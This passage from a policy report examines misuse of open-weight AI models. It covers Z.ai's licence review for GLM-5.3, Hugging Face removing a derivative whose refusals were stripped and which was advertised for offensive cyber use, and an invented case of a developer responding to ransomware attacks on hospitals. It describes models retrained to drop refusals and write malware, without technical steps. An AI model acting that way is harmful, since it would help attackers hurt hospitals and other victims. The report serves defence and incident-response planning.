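Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The condition could help Z.ai monitor an open-weight model. The largest cloud companies could bring GLM-5.3 to more customers than anyone else, and Z.ai could refuse to approve them unless they logged requests, banned abusive accounts and told it about serious misuse. But noze mentions no such requirements in the licence, so they would apply only if Z.ai asked for them in a review.

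The condition doesn't cover most of the people and companies that might cause trouble. A hosting company with $1 billion in revenue needs no review, even if it accepts anonymous customers and keeps no logs. The licence also exempts companies that build the model into particular features of their own products, and services that only pass requests to someone else's servers. The condition doesn't apply to people who run the model privately. The companies it covers probably already have staff looking for abuse, while an attacker would prefer a small host that doesn't check.

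Such a review also gives Z.ai influence over the competitors best able to sell its model for less than it can. Z.ai's condition at least concerns security, unlike Moonshot's condition for Kimi K2, which requires large companies to display the model's name. The licence does not otherwise restrict what people use the model for, so making a derivative for cyberattacks would not by itself break its terms. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page shows that it released that model under the MIT licence, which does not include even the review condition.

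Z.ai has had little time to apply what it learned to another flagship. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) still described GLM-5.3 as the company's flagship on 29 October. The release terms of GLM-5.3's successor will be better evidence of whether Z.ai regards the delay and the review as regular policy.

### The model Hugging Face removed

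In early October, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". "Abliterated" means someone has removed the model's refusals. Stokel-Walker reported the takedown in Transformer on 11 November, linking to a security blog that had described it earlier.

Audnai's other models remained online. They included another uncensored version of GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests, and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Users had to accept conditions before downloading the GLM-5.3 version, but this did not change the model's behavior.

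Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy depends on what a model is designed for, so an uncensored model does not necessarily break it. This could explain why the company removed the version advertised for attacks and kept the one that was only uncensored. But Stokel-Walker found other models on the site that were advertised similarly. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a person types. This derivative seems to fall under the prohibition at least as clearly as the model that Hugging Face removed.

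Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed Audnai's model and not the others. The company often acts on individual complaints, as it did with the deepfake models, so perhaps someone had reported only that one. Stokel-Walker does not identify anyone who asked for the removal or report any action by Z.ai. Z.ai could have reported Audnai's model under Hugging Face's policy, but there is no public evidence that it did.

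In one snapshot, the official GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones. One Z.ai employee could have read all 40 descriptions in a day, but would have missed any derivative whose maker had not named GLM-5.3 as its parent.

A stricter policy would also affect security testers and others who use these models for legitimate work. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the Heretic tool for removing refusals, told Transformer that the process simply turns a model into "an answering machine". He also claims that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, disagreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, suggested looking for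 ways to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

Hugging Face could accept Weidmann's argument for general uncensored models and still remove those promoted for crime. But uploaders could avoid such a rule by changing a model's name or description. Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3 model has the same name as the deleted one, except for the words "for offensive cyber". If the weights are also the same, Hugging Face removed only the copy advertised for cyberattacks and still hosts an identical one.

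## What a developer can do once serious misuse is discovered

When Hugging Face removed the version of GLM-5.3 advertised for cyberattacks, there was no public sign that Z.ai was involved. A developer in Z.ai's position can't disable the copies people already have, but it can make a harmful derivative harder to find, help the people under attack, and restrict its next model. It has to start choosing among these options within hours, with incomplete evidence.

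### Response plans and who carries them out

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts cybersecurity incident response into a four-stage plan for AI developers: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. In the execution stage, the developer restricts its model by blocking users, limiting requests, removing features, forbidding some applications or shutting the model down. These restrictions all require control over access, and the paper states that they are largely unenforceable for open models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that calls for AI incident playbooks, lists similar tasks for AI providers, such as revoking API access and returning to an earlier version. It also recommends guidance for organisations under attack, which would be useful whichever kind of model the attacker had.

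Other parts of the plan by O'Brien and colleagues suit open-weight models better. Any developer can decide in advance what will trigger a response, who will take charge and whom to contact in government.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, divides responsibility for handling misuse among four groups. Developers and model hubs should both take reports from outsiders and set criteria for withdrawing a model. Developers should also watch public forums for misuse, and hubs should penalise accounts that break their rules. Application builders can see what their own users do, so they should look for abuse and cut off offenders. Model adapters, who make derivatives, mostly support the other three groups.

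This division is sensible when everyone in the chain is honest, but the adapter may be the person causing the harm, and in that case won't carry out any duties. Partnership on AI also warns that when so many groups share responsibility, some tasks may fall to nobody. Tse and colleagues leave open who is accountable when someone modifies a released model to do harm.

### An invented attack on hospitals

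In an invented case, a company called Fernhill publishes the weights of a language model, Fernhill-1, under a licence that forbids cyberattacks. It also sells access through its own API. Thirty days later, a security firm tells Fernhill that criminals used a derivative of the model in ransomware attacks on three hospitals. The firm found the derivative's weights on a server the criminals had rented. An anonymous account had uploaded the same derivative to a model hub two weeks earlier, and other accounts have since posted nine compressed copies. Another 500 uploads on the hub are listed as derivatives of Fernhill-1, and nearly all of them are harmless.

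The table compares Fernhill's options. The times are rough estimates for this example.

| Option | Whom it reaches | Who must cooperate | Time to take effect | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the official files | New downloaders, and software that fetches the files automatically | Nobody, if Fernhill controls the page | Minutes | Existing copies and re-uploads |
| Ask hubs to remove the derivative | People looking for a ready-made attack model | Each hub | Days | Private copies, and sites that ignore the request |
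| End the licence or sue | Uploaders and companies that Fernhill can identify | Lawyers, courts and sometimes hubs | Days for a letter, months or years for a lawsuit | Anonymous criminals |
| Publish a corrected version | Honest users who switch | Application builders and hosting companies | Weeks or months | The attackers' copy |
| Block the user on hosted services | Attackers who rent access to a model | Other hosting companies, for anything beyond Fernhill's API | Minutes on Fernhill's API, days elsewhere | Models on the attackers' own servers |
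| Warn victims and authorities | Hospitals, police and cybersecurity agencies | Recipients who can act on the warning | Hours | Hospitals without the staff or money to respond |
| Give defenders tools or detection signals | Security firms, software makers and hospital IT staff | The investigators and the makers of affected software | Days for signals, weeks or longer for repairs | Attackers who change their methods |
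| Restrict the next model | Everyone who would have downloaded it | Nobody | At the next release | Fernhill-1 and rival models |

Fernhill can do only two things on its own, withdraw the official files and restrict the next model, and neither helps the three hospitals. Fernhill needs other people to help the hospitals, so it should contact those people first.

### The first day

Fernhill's duty manager should have the authority to send warnings and block API accounts without waiting for an executive. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the leader of a security team shuts down a hosted model while the chief executive is asleep, as the company's plan allows.

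The manager also has to judge whether the report is true. A file named after Fernhill-1 proves little, since anyone can choose a file name. If the investigators share the weights, Fernhill's staff can compare them with the original. With only one pair of models to test, they could probably confirm the same day that the model was derived from Fernhill-1. To show that the criminals used it against the hospitals, Fernhill also needs evidence from the attack itself, such as time-stamped logs of the model writing the same commands found on the hospitals' computers.

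Fernhill should warn other hospitals before it has all of this, because a late warning could leave a hospital unable to treat patients, while a mistaken one would take up a few hours of staff time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the information sharing and analysis centers through which companies exchange intelligence about threats. Fernhill should include advice that hospitals can follow without knowing which model the attackers used. Examples from Bengio and colleagues of defences against AI-enabled attacks include dividing a network into sections so that staff can isolate infected machines, and keeping backups offline so that an organisation can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom.

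The duty manager should then check whether the criminals also used Fernhill's API. The investigators may have internet addresses or payment details that match a customer account. Fernhill should save that account's logs before they are automatically deleted, and would normally block the account at once. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that defenders sometimes learn more if attackers don't know they have been detected. The police might therefore ask Fernhill to leave the account open briefly while they trace its owner. Because hospitals are at risk, Fernhill should agree only if it can stop the account from getting any useful help with an attack.

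Withdrawing the official files is harder to justify on the first day. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that halting downloads can slow a model's spread. But Fernhill doesn't yet know whether its model gave the criminals anything they couldn't have got from another model. A sudden withdrawal could also prompt people to rush to save copies, as they did with VibeVoice. Fernhill should pause downloads immediately only if the first evidence suggests that Fernhill-1 is much more useful for such attacks than other models anyone can download.

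### The first week

By the second or third day, Fernhill should have enough evidence to ask the hub to remove the derivative and its nine known copies. Casper and colleagues note that hubs struggle to identify models that break their rules, so a request with links to all ten models is much more useful than a general complaint. Fernhill should say which rule the derivative breaks and attach the evidence. The derivative's page may be enough if the uploader advertised it for attacks. If the page is blank, Fernhill would need the investigators' logs or its own tests to show what the model was designed for.

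Fernhill should also ask the hub to preserve its records before deleting anything. These records may include the uploader's email address and the times of downloads. Police could seek this information through the courts, but only if it still exists.

Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. Removing a derivative mainly affects ordinary users, who depend on someone else to make and upload it. It does little to stop the hospital attackers, who already have theirs. Evidence from removals of deepfake models suggests that many copies disappear from public view and some resurface elsewhere, so Fernhill should search again a week or two later.

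Hosting companies that run the derivative can do more than hubs, because they can stop serving it to every customer at once. Partnership on AI recommends that these companies monitor use of their models and enforce their terms. Fernhill should send these companies the derivative's hash, the names of the compressed copies and any account details it may lawfully share.

Ending the uploader's licence is quick, but it adds little against criminals who already face prison for extortion. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes licence terms as often difficult to enforce, citing the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models. A licence is more useful against a registered company that hosts the derivative and refuses to stop. Fernhill would need to show that it owns the rights, that the company is using its model and that the use breaks the terms. Usually only the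 owner or an appointed agent can enforce a licence, so a small developer might lack the means to enforce even excellent terms. Partnership on AI notes that new ways of funding enforcement may be needed.

### The first month

Once the immediate danger has passed, Fernhill can help defenders prepare for the next attack. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company obtains a leaked model that attackers have been using and trains its detection systems against it. Fernhill could similarly run the derivative on an isolated network and record the commands and malicious code it tends to write. Security firms could turn recurring patterns into detection rules, which would work against any copy of the derivative, at least until the attackers edited its output or switched models.

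Repairs to the hospitals' software would last longer, because they work whatever model the attackers use. If the derivative exploited a flaw in a hospital records system, Fernhill should first tell the software's maker privately. Finding such flaws before release, as Z.ai tried to do with GLM-5.3, is better still, but an actual attack shows which ones are most urgent to fix.

To decide what to do about its next model, Fernhill-2, Fernhill also needs to know how much the derivative contributed to the attacks. Staff could repeat the main steps in a closed test network using the derivative, the original Fernhill-1 and several rival open-weight models. Suppose the derivative completes eight of ten steps and the best rival completes seven. Withdrawing Fernhill-1 would then deny attackers very little. Fernhill would still have reason to be cautious about Fernhill-2, because a more capable model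 might complete all ten steps, or work without a skilled person guiding it.

If so, Fernhill could offer Fernhill-2 through its API first, delay the weights until software makers have fixed the flaws, or keep the weights private. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release, so a delay may protect hospitals only until a rival releases a similar model. The delay is still valuable if hospitals use it to install the fixes, but without a plan for using that time, Fernhill would mostly just lose customers.

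### Why a corrected version does not disarm an attacker

Fernhill might also publish a corrected version of the current model, trained to refuse the requests the criminals made. Unlike OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o, the new version would not reach everyone automatically. Fernhill would add a new file to its page, but the old files on other people's computers would not change. Bengio and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

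Many honest users will switch to a corrected version of the model. Suppose a company has built a customer-service chatbot on Fernhill-1, and strangers have found a way to trick it into writing malicious code. The chatbot inherited this flaw from the original model, so its owner has good reason to switch to a version that is harder to trick. The hospital attackers don't need to switch, because their modified model already works. If the corrected version does something better, they can download it too and retrain it as they did the first.

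The UK AI Security Institute suggests that withdrawing a harmful model and replacing it with a safer one can make the old one obsolete sooner, though this benefit takes longer to appear. It requires the replacement to be better at ordinary work, so that people build their new applications and derivatives on it. But a model that is better at programming may also be better at attacks once somebody retrains it. Before publishing the replacement, Fernhill should therefore retrain a private copy as an attacker would and compare it with the derivative the criminals used, because the new model might give them a more capable tool.

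More durable corrections take longer than a month. The institute, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that removing harmful material from a model's training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as adding safeguards afterwards. Fernhill would have to train a new model to use this method. The method might also work less well against hacking than against biological weapons, because the knowledge needed to attack a computer overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems.

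### The costs of acting

Withdrawing the official files would inconvenience many people who had done nothing wrong. Some companies' software downloads the model whenever a new server starts and would stop working without warning. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on backup systems with customers in safety-critical fields and notifying those customers first. Fernhill-1 has been available for thirty days, whereas they note that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica language model after three days, before many people had come to depend on either.

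Withdrawing the model could also affect people responding to the attacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that Hugging Face, after relying on GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach, recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own for such work. A hospital that had already downloaded Fernhill-1 for this purpose would still have its copy after a withdrawal, but one that hadn't would need to find another model during an emergency.

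The harm from publicity is harder to estimate. If Fernhill names the derivative in a press release, would-be attackers will learn what to search for and that the model has already worked against hospitals. Fernhill could instead send the name and hash privately to hubs, hosting companies and security firms, and publish only a description of the attack and the defences against it. But then small hosts and independent researchers outside the private list couldn't check their own systems. A reasonable compromise is to publish the name once the main hubs have had a few days to act, though journalists may force Fernhill to do so sooner.

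Fernhill could also remove the wrong models. Suppose five more copies of the derivative are hidden among the 500 uploads that name Fernhill-1 as their parent. Fernhill has to compare each upload with the derivative itself, because nearly all 500 come from Fernhill-1 and a test for that wouldn't single out the copies. Compression makes the comparison less exact. If the test finds all five copies but wrongly flags 2% of the other 495 uploads, about ten of the fifteen removal requests would target harmless models, perhaps including one that a hospital uses to summarise patient notes.

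One employee could review all 15 matches in a day or two, so Fernhill has no good reason to send the requests automatically. For doubtful cases, Partnership on AI mentions milder measures, such as warning the uploader or lowering the model in search results. A hub could use these while Fernhill investigates, then restore the model's ranking if the match is false.

### A usable response commitment

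Companies often describe their incident plans too vaguely for outsiders to hold them to anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, 50% for its escalation procedures. G42 had written that "we plan for our response protocols to focus on" rapid remediation. The paper credited G42 for including information sharing with governments and access restrictions, but criticised its language as aspirational and its containment measures as too general.

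Before releasing Fernhill-1, Fernhill could have published a commitment with the following parts. The numbers are illustrative.

- The trigger is credible evidence, from a national emergency team, the police or an established security firm, that somebody used Fernhill-1 or anyone's derivative of it to disrupt an essential service.
- The head of security is responsible, a named deputy takes over in their absence, and either can warn victims and block API accounts alone.
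- Fernhill will answer a report within four hours, alert the authorities within a day, send removal requests within three days of confirming a match, and decide whether to withdraw the official files within a week.
- A warning requires only a credible report. A removal request requires a confirmed match and a breach of the hub's rules or Fernhill's licence.
- Outsiders can report misuse to a monitored address, and Fernhill keeps current contacts at the main hubs, hosting companies and emergency teams.
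- Uploaders can appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and Fernhill will state what would lead it to restore any files it withdraws.
- Fernhill will not publish the weights of another model until it has finished reviewing the incident and explained publicly how the findings affected the release.
- Once a year, Fernhill will publish the number of reports it received, the actions it took and how many removals it reversed.

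The trigger covers other people's derivatives because most misusers would use one, and it is unclear whether such a case would count under Meta's framework. The trigger must also be high enough to exclude minor complaints. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. They suggest pairing each threshold with an action. In one example, if there is evidence that someone has used a hosted model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer holds an emergency meeting and restricts access to approved users. Fernhill would need to pair its thresholds with actions that still work after release.

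Fernhill should set restoration terms that it can meet, unlike Microsoft's original condition for restoring the VibeVoice code. Fernhill could promise to restore its files once outside testers find that the files give attackers no significant advantage over other available models.

A company's lawyers may object that fixed deadlines would force it to act on poor evidence, or that reporting an incident would invite lawsuits. The first objection is weaker if the deadlines only require a company to make a decision and explain it, since Fernhill could then decide after a week to leave its files up. Governments can do more about the fear of lawsuits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points to a principle in the EU's code of practice that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies one less reason to stay silent, although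 a hospital could still sue.

O'Brien and colleagues also recommend training staff on the plan before they need it. Fernhill could send a realistic test report to its public address on a Sunday night and time how long staff take to call a hospital.
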